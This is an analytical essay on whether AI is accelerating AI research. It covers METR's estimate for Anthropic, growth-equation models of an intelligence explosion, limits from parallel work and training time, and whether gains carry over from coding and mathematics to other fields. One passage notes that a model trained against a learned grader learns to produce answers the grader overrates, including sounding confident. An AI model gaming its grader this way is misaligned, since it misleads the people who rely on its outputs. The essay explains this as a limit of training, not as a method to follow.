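If AI speeds up research, models should be improving faster. From August to October 2026, METR staff examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees for the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

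The main public evidence is an index that combines scores on many benchmarks. METR estimates that the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that this speedup didn't come from faster growth in Anthropic's training compute. Anthropic's own earlier estimate was 1.7, and METR's is higher because it includes models that Anthropic hasn't released.

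AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, according to an estimate that METR considers very uncertain. If the pace has doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone makes progress about 1.8 times as fast.

Software progress must have sped up by more than that, since chips also contribute to the total. At a company like the one in the earlier example, with fivefold yearly growth from chips and twofold from software, software progress would have to be about 3.7 times as fast. With sixfold growth from software, at the top of the range of recent estimates, it would have to be about 2.5 times as fast. Both figures are well above the 1.7 that Kwa's estimate implies.

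The index may overstate the speedup. It concentrates on tasks that are easy to check, and Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look fast. METR also lists reasons its estimate could be too low, such as signs that some growth rates have recently risen again. If the index is roughly right, AI helps Anthropic's research more than the company's code output suggests.

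Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information and took out most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a statement included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up might help others go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the research. METR had no obvious reason to flatter the company. It judged that Anthropic's own public risk report from August understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

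### The likely range in late 2026

Forecasters outside the companies gave lower figures at the start of the year. In *My picture of the present in AI*, Greenblatt estimated that AI sped up research engineering about 1.4 times at the start of 2026, and 1.6 times at OpenAI and Anthropic by spring. By August, the AI Futures Project was citing his private estimate of 1.7 times for all labour in AI research, which is about 1.3 times for research as a whole under his own conversion rule. Kokotajlo's median estimate for coding alone was 2 times at that point. Kokotajlo based his estimate partly on Anthropic's staff survey and Greenblatt's view, so the two forecasters' estimates aren't independent.

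METR's November figures were higher than many of these forecasters had expected. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

The evidence best supports an estimate that AI makes coding at the leading companies about 2 to 4.5 times as fast. The low end is Kokotajlo's August estimate, and the high end comes from Anthropic's code output, corrected for AI writing wordier code. Agents have improved since both, so the true figure is more likely above this range than below it.

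AI probably speeds up AI research as a whole by a factor of about 1.3 to 2.5, and a factor between 1.5 and 2 seems most likely. Estimates based on researchers' productivity support the lower half of the range, while the progress of Anthropic's models supports the upper half. Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic. OpenAI's researchers use AI just as heavily, but nobody has published a comparable outside study of OpenAI. A company with weaker models or fewer chips to run them would presumably gain less.

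Uplift on coding is also growing quickly. Kokotajlo estimated that the amount by which it exceeds 1 doubles about every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of about 20. Starting from 2 in August 2026, uplift would reach 20 in spring 2028 if this trend held. But if coding was half of the original work and nothing else became faster, coding 20 times faster would make researchers only 1.9 times as productive under Amdahl's law, or 4.5 times under a Cobb–Douglas model.

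## Would each improvement make the next one come faster?

If AI doubles the speed of a company's research and then gets no better at it, the research stays twice as fast but doesn't keep accelerating. For progress to keep speeding up, each new system has to speed up research by more than the increasing difficulty of the remaining problems slows it down. Economists already had an equation for this balance, because in most technologies new ideas become harder to find while more people look for them.

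### The growth equation

The economist Charles Jones introduced the equation in 1995 to explain economic growth. Chan and colleagues apply it to AI in this form:

*dA/dt* = *A*^(1−β) × *E*^λ

Here *A* is the quality of the software, *dA/dt* is how fast it improves, and *E* is research effort, meaning the number of researchers adjusted for their skill and speed. The exponent λ sets how much extra researchers help. At λ = 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress, while at λ = 0.5 it raises the speed by only 41%, because researchers duplicate work or get in each other's way. The exponent β sets how quickly new ideas get harder to find. The equation leaves out limits on compute and data.

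Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate of software quality:

growth rate = *E*^λ / *A*^β

With a fixed staff, growth slows as the software improves. If β is 1, each doubling of the software's quality halves its growth rate, so a company needs more and more researchers to keep that rate steady.

Full automation changes this because better software then supplies the researchers. Suppose *A* measures how cheaply a company can run an AI researcher. When *A* doubles, the company can run twice as many on the same chips, so *E* doubles too. If *A* measures the efficiency of training instead, the company gets more capable researchers, not more of them. Chan and colleagues assume that research effort still rises in proportion, though they admit this is questionable. In both cases *E* = *kA* for some constant *k*, and the growth rate becomes

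growth rate = *k*^λ × *A*^(λ−β)

If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises as the software improves, so each doubling comes sooner than the last. Researchers usually express this condition as a ratio, *r* = λ/β, which they call the returns to research effort. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1, stays exponential if *r* is 1, and slows if *r* is below 1.

### A tenfold pace in 17 months

Chan and colleagues work through an example with λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which makes *r* about 1.39. Each doubling of software quality then multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so each doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before. The growth rate reaches ten times its starting value after about 8.5 doublings, when the software is about 360 times better than at the start.

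The calculation starts from an estimate that software progress currently doubles training efficiency every 4.5 months. The second doubling takes about 3.4 months, the third 2.6, and the ninth 16 days. All nine take about 17 months.

The calculation starts at full automation with progress still at today's pace, so it leaves out any jump that automation might bring. The result is also sensitive to how long the first doubling takes. If software efficiency doubled only once a year at the start, as in the earlier example of a company with twofold annual growth, progress would take nearly four years to reach ten times its starting pace.

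The value of λ is odd. At 1.40, doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, whereas economists usually assume that λ is at most 1 because of duplicated work. A lower λ doesn't change *r* if β falls in proportion, but it makes the acceleration much slower:

| λ | β | *r* | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Software gain needed for a tenfold pace | Time to a tenfold pace |
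|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 1.01 | 1.39 | 76% | 360-fold | 17 months |
| 1.00 | 0.72 | 1.39 | 82% | 3,900-fold | 23 months |
| 0.50 | 0.36 | 1.39 | 91% | 15-million-fold | 44 months |

So *r* determines whether progress accelerates but not how quickly. With λ at 0.5, software might also run out of room for improvement long before it became 15 million times better.

### Where the estimates of *r* come from

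Nobody has observed fully automated AI research, so estimates of *r* come from the record of human research. If software quality has grown at a steady rate, then *E*^λ / *A*^β must have stayed constant while both *E* and *A* grew. That is possible only if *r* equals the growth rate of software quality divided by the growth rate of research effort.

Cunningham and colleagues make a rough estimate of *r* by assuming that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both tripled each year, which gives an *r* of 1. They also cite a newer estimate that efficiency has grown tenfold a year across all of AI development, not just pretraining. With the same growth in effort, *r* would be 2.1. Their measure of effort includes compute as well as labour, so the returns to labour alone, with compute fixed, would be lower.

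Chan and colleagues take their values from *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments* by Ho and Whitfill (2025), which estimates *r* for three subfields of AI research. The central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9, but the 90% intervals are wide: 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21. Only the last interval excludes a slowdown (*r* below 1). In Forethought's earlier study, Eth and Davidson (2025) also compared past progress with past research effort and concluded that *r* could well be above 1.

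More data of the same kind might not help much, because compute grew rapidly throughout the period. Some gains, such as those from the transformer, appear only at large scale. An estimate that credits these gains to research gives a higher *r* than there would be with a fixed supply of chips.

Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example of how the historical record could mislead. Suppose an AI's capability equals its training compute multiplied by either its software quality or its training compute, whichever is smaller. While compute stays ahead of software quality, better software raises capability in proportion. If compute stopped growing, software quality would soon overtake it and further software improvements would add nothing, a limit nobody could predict from the historical record.

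Other errors could make *r* too low. Most estimates cover pretraining and leave out progress in post-training and scaffolding. They also don't account for the possibility that one brilliant researcher can do what any number of mediocre ones can't. If that's true, more capable AI would add more to research effort than the equation implies. Ho and Whitfill also measured effort crudely, by counting the people who had published papers in each subfield. If important ideas came from neighbouring fields that grew faster or slower, the estimate could be too high or too low.

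Ho and Whitfill think experiments are needed to settle the question. An experiment can change the number of researchers while holding compute fixed, which has never happened in the history of AI.

### Thorstad's objection from diminishing returns

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that diminishing returns make sustained acceleration unlikely. For example, chip density doubled about every two years for decades, but by the 2010s each doubling took about 18 times as much research effort as in the early 1970s. Thorstad also points out that exponential growth in computing power has often produced only linear gains in performance, as in chess. He thinks the claim of an intelligence explosion is so extraordinary that its defenders need very strong evidence.

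The growth equation already includes diminishing returns, through β. Thorstad's objection succeeds only if ideas get harder to find faster than new researchers can make up for it, and the chip example is evidence against this. Between 1971 and 2014, chip density doubled about 21 times while research effort doubled about four times, so *r* was roughly 5. If every doubling of density had also doubled the number of chip researchers, progress would have accelerated despite diminishing returns. For labour alone, *r* would be lower, because effort is measured by spending, which includes equipment.

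The conclusion we draw from the chess example depends on the choice of scale. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, by the philosopher Toby Ord, points out that the usual chess rating, Elo, is a logarithm of playing strength. If we measure strength by the odds of beating a fixed opponent, a player whose rating rises steadily is improving exponentially. The example still gives us reason to question the step from *A* to *E*, because research effort won't double if doubling the efficiency of training makes AI researchers only slightly more useful.

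Thorstad's argument about the burden of proof is stronger. Two of the three intervals for *r* extend well below 1, so the historical evidence leaves acceleration plausible but doesn't establish it.

### How many researchers can work at once?

The equation also assumes that a company can always speed up progress by adding researchers, however many it already has. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) argues that this can't be right. A robot factory won't double its productivity in ten minutes, no matter how many engineers join the team. Engineers have to find, install and test each improvement, usually several times over, and some of these steps can't start until others finish.

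AI research has the same problem. Some calculations in a training run depend on earlier ones, so more chips let a company run more experiments at once but don't make each one finish sooner. A group of researchers is also less useful when its members think alike. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

Trammell therefore adds a second quantity to the model, the technology for dividing up research and putting the results back together. Software that coordinates a team of agents is an example. At any moment, useful research effort is limited by either the supply of researchers or this technology, whichever is scarcer. The outcome depends on how fast the technology improves:

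- If it keeps up with the number of researchers, the standard result holds.
- If it improves more slowly than that but faster than the software itself, progress still accelerates, though less sharply.
- If it improves only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it keep rising.

An *r* above 1 is then no longer enough for an explosion, although an *r* below 1 still rules one out in this model. Trammell thinks an explosion will probably happen anyway. AI researchers should be easier to coordinate than people, because a new copy can start with everything the others know. That could bring a large one-off gain, but there would still be a limit on how many of them can work usefully at once.

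Hardly anyone has studied this limit. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same well-defined problem, such as making a small language model cheaper to train, and comparing their progress over a fixed period. Keeping the period fixed would help separate the effect of crowding from the effect of the problem getting harder. Researchers could then improve the coordination software and see whether larger groups became useful.

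### Better researchers instead of more of them

The AI Futures Project avoids much of the crowding problem by basing its takeoff model on research taste. Once AI does all the software research, improvements in taste alone might make each doubling of AI's uplift on that research come faster than the last, which the project calls a "taste-only singularity". Whether this happens depends on how much more a top researcher learns from an experiment than a median one, how fast AI's taste improves as effective compute grows, and how fast ideas get harder to find.

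In the median case of the December 2025 model, each doubling took 20% longer than the one before, so there was no such singularity. Successive doublings got faster in 38% of the simulations. In 17%, they sped up at least as much as in the project's earlier *AI 2027* model, where each doubling took about 0.7 times as long as the last.

Suppose the first doubling takes six months. If each one takes 20% longer than the last, five doublings take about 45 months. If each takes 0.7 times as long as the last, they take about 17 months. The slower case would still bring a large change, but society would have more than two extra years to respond.

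The second of the three quantities, how fast AI's taste improves, accounts for most of the difference from *AI 2027*. The forecasters estimated it from how quickly AI had passed through the range of human ability on other measures. This evidence is indirect, since research taste might not follow the same pattern. The doubling every three months in *TasteVal* is more direct evidence, but training compute was also growing during that period, so it doesn't show how fast taste would improve with fixed compute.

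The taste-only calculation also leaves out new chips and any further help from better coding. The full model includes both, and its results range from a takeoff within months to progress that stalls until more compute arrives. Using parameters from Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, the model reached superintelligence within a year of an Automated Coder in 26% of cases. Lifland raised this to 30% to account for factors the model omits, such as automated hardware research.

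The project's August 2026 revision made takeoff somewhat slower overall, and very fast takeoffs less likely, because it added the time a company needs to train a model with new algorithms. The earlier version had let AI systems benefit from those algorithms without that wait. The revision also used early results from a new test of research taste, which led Lifland to estimate that AI's taste improves about a tenth faster than he had thought. Kokotajlo kept his estimate, which was already higher.

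### The time needed for each round

Generation time can't easily shrink to zero, mainly because training takes time. The standard equation ignores generation time, treating every tiny improvement as immediately available for making the next. So whenever *r* is above 1, software quality in the equation becomes infinite at a definite date. With the values Chan and colleagues use, that date is about 19 months after full automation.

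*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that if improvement comes in separate rounds, and each round takes at least some minimum time, only a finite number of rounds can happen before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so the total stays finite however large the gains. Growth can become infinite by some date only if the length of the rounds shrinks towards zero quickly enough. If the first round takes two years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many rounds fit into four years. If instead the second round takes half as long as the first, the third takes a third as long as the first, and so on, the total time has no limit and growth never becomes infinite.

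Growth can be extremely fast even if a minimum generation time keeps it from reaching infinity in a finite time. Suppose a new model arrives every three months, and its capability level is the previous model's level plus the square of that level. Starting from 2, the level rises to 6, 42, 1,806 and then more than 3 million, all within a year. This rule is only an illustration, and nobody expects AI research to follow it.

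Ord considers a gentler path more plausible. On this path, progress starts exponential, at a pace set by human researchers. As AI takes over their work, each round of improvement gets shorter and the growth rate climbs. Once the rounds can't get any shorter, progress becomes exponential again at a much higher rate. Eventually it levels off as the remaining improvements run out.

The 17-month example reaches this limit early. Its ninth doubling takes 16 days, while a large training run can take three months or more. Suppose the company upgrades its AI researchers only once every three months, using a new model that includes all the improvements found so far. With the same λ and β, a 360-fold gain in software would take about 27 months instead of 17, and progress would by then be three to four times as fast as today instead of ten times. Improvements that need no retraining, such as code that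 runs the same model with less compute, would shorten the delay, as would more efficient training.

A short stretch of rapid growth can't show which path AI is on. If a measure of intelligence grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, economists' usual equation would suggest it was heading for infinity. But if the growth rate kept rising by ten percentage points a month, the measure would never reach infinity. Ord suggests that governments require leading companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for reinforcement learning on checkable tasks.

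Ord defines *r* as 1 + λ − β rather than λ/β. Both definitions put the threshold for acceleration at 1. With the values that Chan and colleagues use, both give 1.39, but only because β is close to 1. In the last row of the table above, λ/β is still 1.39 while Ord's *r* is 1.14.

### How close are current systems to sustaining an acceleration?

All these models describe research after full automation. While people still do part of the work, doubling software quality won't double research effort, so the condition is harder to meet. Cunningham and colleagues define a "self-sustaining acceleration" as one AI can drive without growth in outside inputs such as human labour and training compute. Such an acceleration requires strong enough feedback but not full automation.

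They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks. By their figures, doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points. If *r* is 1, those 4.5 points have to double research effort, or raise it by roughly 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching to the newer model had made its research about 15% more productive.

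The actual gain seems to have been smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI gave engineers little measurable help. In spring 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that AI had made them four times as productive. If that were true, and the increase came over those 16 points, the gain would be about 9% per point. Doubling software efficiency would then raise research effort by just under half, but research effort needs to double.

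Even 9% is probably too high. If AI made research as a whole 1.5 to 2 times as fast over the same 16 points, in line with the earlier estimate, research sped up by about 2.6% to 4.4% per point. A doubling of software efficiency would then raise research effort by only 12% to 21%.

The 15% threshold is uncertain too. If *r* were 2.1, as the higher estimate of software progress implies, the threshold would drop to about 7% per point, which is below the 9% figure but still above the lower range. In a note, METR researchers who worked on the paper describe its calibration as "very loose" and a first draft. The evidence suggests that AI has not yet reached a self-sustaining acceleration, but it is too imprecise to show how far away that is.

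These are also averages over more than a year, and the gain per point appears to be rising. Cunningham and colleagues note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Chan and colleagues think newer systems are probably approaching the threshold. But crossing it might bring only a temporary growth spurt.

The definition of self-sustaining acceleration holds chips and staff fixed, but AI companies are unlikely to do so. More capable AI brings in revenue, which pays for more chips and data, and these help produce better AI. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) adds this economic feedback to the feedback within research. In a simple simulation based on recent trends, fully automating software research and automating just 5% of the work in other sectors led to infinite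 growth within six years. If each generation of AI takes some minimum time to develop, growth can't become infinite, but it could still be very fast. The simulation also assumes that AI already does all software research, which it does not.

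## Would better AI research make AI better at everything else?

Even if AI research began to accelerate on its own, AI could become extraordinarily good at research, coding and mathematics but remain below top human experts in other fields for years. Or the faster research could soon improve its other abilities too, and AI would match top experts in every field within months. Chan and colleagues consider the first outcome possible and note that it would give society more time to respond. The growth equation describes the quality of AI software with a single number, so it can't be used to tell the two outcomes apart.

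### One measure can explode while another levels off

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord shows how a single number can mislead. Engineers often rate a machine by its mean time between failures, the average time it runs before something goes wrong. Suppose an AI makes mistakes at random but at a steady average rate. If *A* is its mean time between failures in hours, its chance of finishing a one-hour task without a mistake is e^(−1/*A*):

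| Mean time between failures | Chance of a faultless hour |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 37% |
| 10 hours | 90% |
| 100 hours | 99% |
| 1,000 hours | 99.9% |

The first column can keep rising tenfold forever, while the second can never pass 100%. Ord sees nothing paradoxical in the mean time between failures going to infinity on some date, since that would only mean the AI had stopped making mistakes at this kind of task.

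Similarly, as the time horizon in METR's formula goes to infinity, the chance of success approaches 100% for tasks of every length. An AI with an infinite horizon would therefore be perfectly reliable at the kinds of tasks METR uses, which are mostly in software. It might still be unable to learn on the job, learn from a few examples or come up with original ideas, because the tasks don't test those abilities. Another AI could also surpass it at software by solving harder problems with much less compute.

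So a narrow measure of ability can explode while a broader one levels off, and expert parity depends on a very broad one.

### Why checkable work improves first

Reinforcement learning requires many scored attempts, so it works best where scoring is cheap. Suppose a skill needs a million of them (all the figures here are invented). Scoring them would cost $100 if a program could check each attempt for a hundredth of a cent, $50 million if an expert paid $100 an hour had to spend half an hour on each, and $1 billion if each needed a $1,000 laboratory experiment. With experiments, an attempt that builds on an earlier result would also have to wait until the earlier experiment ends.

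Scores can also be wrong. If a judge picks the better of two answers only 60% of the time, a company needs about 65 independent judgements of the same pair for a majority vote to be right 95% of the time, while a reliable scoring program needs to run only once. If the judges share a bias, such as a liking for confident answers, extra judgements don't correct it, and the model learns to sound confident.

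A company can spend less on expert opinion by training a second model to predict it and using that model as the grader. Each score then costs almost nothing, but the model being trained learns to produce whatever the grader rates highly, including answers the grader overrates.

Feedback is easiest to get in AI research, coding and mathematics, while researchers in medicine and biology have to wait for results from outside a computer. It may take years to see whether a business strategy works, and even then it may be impossible to tell whether the strategy was good or just lucky.

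Matching top human experts here means matching them only at cognitive work, but much of what experts know comes from the physical world. To improve on what cardiologists already know, for example, an AI needs results from patients, who may take months or years to recover or get worse.

### Data that nobody has collected

Pretraining uses human text instead of scores, but the supply of text is also becoming a limit. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that after 2028, internet data will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress. Experts can write demonstrations for a model to copy, but they may struggle to write useful ones once the model surpasses them.

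Companies have models produce some of their own training data, which works well when something can filter out the mistakes. A model can write a million proofs, and a proof checker can discard the wrong ones. Training on the remaining proofs teaches the model to do reliably what it had managed only sometimes. The same model could write a million diagnoses of imaginary patients, but no program could check which were right, and training on them might mostly reinforce the model's existing errors.

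Ord adds that the available data lack much information about many fields, especially knowledge that people can't put into words and knowledge of particular circumstances. An experienced nurse may sense that a patient is about to get worse but be unable to explain why. A company's longtime staff may know why it dropped a supplier ten years ago, though nobody wrote the reason down. Faster AI research can't recover facts that aren't in any data, so an AI could be very intelligent and still lack some skills.

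This limit may not be permanent. Once an AI works in a hospital or an office, it can ask people questions and record what happens, and its developer can train later models on the results if the customer agrees. Kokotajlo similarly suggests that a great many agents could pool their experience. But the experience builds up only as fast as work in the hospital or office proceeds, and faster AI research does little to change that.

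### Mathematics has raced ahead

Progress in mathematics in 2026 shows how far one AI ability can get ahead of the rest. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved within six months. The previous record for a whole year was four. In November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about prime numbers that had gone unproven for more than 150 years.

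Many of these results were also cheap. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) describes a batch that OpenAI released on 6 October. OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 open problems, and the model produced results on 372. It fully solved 63% of those and solved special cases of another 27%. The average result took about as much compute as ChatGPT Pro normally uses in three hours, worth very roughly $100 to $1,000.

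Even within mathematics, the model fully solved only about 6% of the 4,000 problems. OpenAI has not published data on the problems its model failed to solve, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026). Outsiders therefore can't tell whether those problems were just harder or needed abilities that the model lacks.

A count of discoveries is also a poor measure of their value. METR's *Q* (2026) looks at a similar surge in reports of software vulnerabilities. Reports of more severe flaws generally accelerated less than reports of minor ones. Databases of flaws that attackers had exploited grew much more slowly than databases of all known flaws.

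Commentators disagree about what the Riemann proof implies for other fields. In a comment quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Yudkowsky argued that the methods behind the proof should make AI "very good at anything you can definitely test", including AI research. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* raises the possibility that this kind of intelligence doesn't extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding, in which case AI might solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding.

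Both could be right, because Yudkowsky's claim covers only work that has a definite test. A wedding plan, for example, can't be definitively tested before the wedding. His claim supports predicting a large acceleration in much of AI research, but it doesn't imply that AI will match top human experts at everything soon afterward.

Alpöge's account suggests a further limit. He decided which two ideas to combine and found the right setting for them, and Claude far outpaced him towards the end. The work is divided similarly in AI research, where AI is better at pursuing a goal than at choosing one.

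### Forecasting suggests some carry-over

Forecasting is a better test of whether ability spreads to other fields, because the questions cover politics, business and science and require judgement. The forecasting platform Metaculus has repeatedly compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI bots. The results below are from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026). A score of zero means a tie, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

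| Season | Bot team's average score per question |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer gap was far too small to distinguish from chance. Four of the ten professionals still outscored every bot, but professionals took only six of the top ten places, down from nine the season before.

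The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* describes a similar result from July 2026. Superforecasters are people with outstanding forecasting records, and ForecastBench is the institute's own test. De Neufville (2026), a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, reports a change of mind in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, having written a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters. De Neufville had doubted them partly because they didn't seem able to produce insights near the frontier of human knowledge, but their success with open problems in mathematics removed that reason.

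These results show that AI can reach top human level outside coding and mathematics, but they are weaker evidence that training in coding and mathematics was the cause. Between the third quarter of 2024 and the second quarter of 2025, time horizons in software kept growing while the forecasting bots fell further behind the professionals. Some of that change may be noise, because each season uses different questions. The later improvement could also have come from better software for finding news or from practice on old forecasting questions.

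Forecasting is also easier to check than it looks. Each question eventually has a definite answer, and a developer can avoid the wait by scoring a model's answers to thousands of past questions, provided the model hasn't already seen the outcomes. By contrast, few questions about management or scientific strategy have an answer that everyone will accept, even years later.

### Open-ended work has lagged

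Results are worse for work without a definite answer. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They had leading agents try open-ended AI research and write papers on it, and expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers.

Reviewers also reject many human papers, so the result shows that the agents fell short but not by how much. The gap widens whenever AI improves faster at checkable work than at open-ended work, so it can grow even while open-ended ability is improving. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the test regularly with newer models, which should show whether open-ended ability is also rising.

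A more direct test of carry-over would give one copy of a model extra reinforcement learning on mathematics and code, and give another copy the same amount of compute for different training. Experts who didn't know which copy was which would then grade both on legal advice, medical cases and research proposals. Comparing successive commercial models can't show whether gains carry over, because a company usually changes the data, model size and training methods together.

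Lambert was surprised that the instruction-following data used to train the Tülu 3 model also improved its mathematics. This suggests that training one skill can improve a very different one, and that such effects are hard to predict. It is therefore unclear whether training a model to prove theorems would also make it better at negotiation.

### Would automated researchers fix the remaining weaknesses?

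Automated researchers could work directly on AI's weaknesses, rather than relying on progress in mathematics and coding to improve everything else as a side effect. These weaknesses include continual learning and data efficiency, both of which Kokotajlo expects automated researchers to fix soon. Better data efficiency would reduce the amount of expensive feedback AI needs. In the invented example above, a method that needed a hundredth as many laboratory experiments would cut the cost from $1 billion to $10 million.

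Philosophical Multicore's *Don't Treat AI's Skillset as Static* (2026) argues that people often wrongly assume AI will improve only at what it already does well. AI couldn't write working code until 2021, and has written it without supervision only since 2025. In 2021 it also couldn't reliably do arithmetic. It would therefore be a break with recent history if AI gained no new skills.

The essay unintentionally illustrates its own point. According to a footnote, almost all AI proofs so far had been counterexamples, which are cases that show a general statement is false. Six weeks later, by Leech and colleagues' count, counterexamples made up only 21% of OpenAI's results.

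This record is good evidence that AI's weaknesses aren't fixed, but weaker evidence of how quickly the last ones will disappear. Philosophical Multicore doesn't claim to establish the order in which AI will gain new skills. Its main examples, code and mathematics, are fields in which a program can check the work, so they may be a poor guide to how long other fields will take.

If AI is weak at open-ended work because nobody knows how to train it for that work, someone has to invent a training method. Inventing one may itself require the kind of open-ended research that Kapoor and colleagues found agents do poorly. In that case, people would have to supply the key ideas at their usual pace until AI could do such research.

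AI researchers with mediocre judgement about which training methods would work could still find some better ones by trying many, because a new method is easier to evaluate than to invent. A company could train a model with each proposed method, ask experts to grade a few hundred pieces of the model's work, and keep the methods that raised the grades. Expert grading is too expensive to use a million times during training, but a company could afford it once for each promising method.

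Faster AI research helps less in fields where AI must also wait for real-world results. For example, AI might need four years of research to match experts in one field. In a second field, it might need the same research followed by two years of results from patients, or six years in total. If AI research becomes ten times faster, AI would match experts in about five months in the first field and in about two years and five months in the second.

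The second field is still two years behind the first, but at the new pace, companies do twenty years' worth of the old research in that time. AI could go far beyond human experts in the first field before it matched them in the second. Even if a better method halved the need for patient results, the delay would still be a year, long enough for companies to do ten years' worth of research at the old pace.

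In this example, making AI research a hundred times faster instead of ten times would barely shorten the delay in the second field. Once research is fast, the length of the uneven period depends mostly on how much outside evidence the slowest fields need. Expert parity could follow quickly if existing records contain enough of that evidence and AI only needs better ways to learn from them. If the evidence doesn't exist yet, reaching parity will take at least as long as gathering it.

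### How long after automated coding would expert parity come?

The AI Futures Project's forecasts are the most directly relevant to the gap between an Automated Coder and expert parity. In August 2026 the project clarified that all its forecasts assume AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down, so they aren't predictions of what will happen.

The project's model also assumes that progress on data is proportional to progress on algorithms, which leaves out most of the delay in the patient example. Lifland guessed that modelling data separately would slightly lengthen the wait for an Automated Coder, especially if companies can't fully rely on model-generated data. But he expects the later stages to go faster than the model predicts, mainly because it omits automated hardware research, faster chip production and automation in the rest of the economy.

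Another of the project's forecasters adjusted the simulated gaps directly. To allow for automated hardware research, the forecaster gave each simulation a maximum gap of two years, five years, ten years or no maximum, with equal probability. By itself, this halves the probability of a gap longer than five years and cuts the probability of one longer than two years by a quarter. The forecaster also gave a quarter of the simulations a minimum gap of six months, because real research may include sequential steps that the model leaves out.

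That forecaster also thought it plausible that a lack of good judgement and reliable behaviour, more than a lack of technical skill, would delay the Automated Coder itself. If judgement and reliability improve more slowly than technical skill and nothing can substitute for them, growth in coding uplift will slow before AI reaches that milestone. Uneven abilities would then delay the start of the takeoff as well as its end.

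Lifland explains the reasoning behind the older *AI 2027* scenario in the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*. The forecasters estimated how long people would take to get from one milestone to the next without AI's help, then divided by how much AI would speed up the work. As Lifland roughly remembered it, people would need three years to get from a superhuman coder to a superhuman AI researcher. With AI making research five times faster, that becomes a little over seven months. In the scenario, superintelligence arrives about a year after AI automates coding, and robots and industry build up rapidly over the next year.

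The method is reasonable for milestones that depend only on research. But it would make the wait for expert parity look too short if some of the years humans alone would need would be spent waiting for evidence from outside the company, such as whether patients recover. A fivefold speed-up in research wouldn't make that evidence arrive five times faster.

Lifland also said that there is a limit to how far coding alone can advance AI. In the project's newer model, unlimited coding labour makes progress about 15 times faster if research taste stays at today's level.

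Forecasters outside the project disagree widely about timing. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, published in November 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel predicted that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Those dates imply a gap of perhaps one or two years between the two milestones. AI's rapid progress in mathematics was a major reason for his prediction, so the prediction depends partly on AI progressing similarly fast in fields with slower feedback.

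In a debate that Patel published two weeks later, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040. Full automation is harder to reach than expert parity, since it presumably also requires capable robots and employers who choose to use the technology. Patel's date for matching experts is therefore compatible with Erdil's date for full automation.

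## Could a new kind of AI cause a rapid takeoff without self-improvement?

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, predicts in *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) that someone will discover a new kind of AI that learns roughly as the human brain does. He expects it to become superintelligent within about two years of when it can first do anything impressive, and perhaps within a week, with self-improvement playing only a small part. Most forecasts of expert parity instead assume that companies will keep improving the kind of AI they build now, with AI doing a growing share of the work.

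On this view, uneven abilities are a weakness of language models, and the next kind of AI wouldn't share it. A system that could learn any field would become excellent at AI research at about the same time as everything else.

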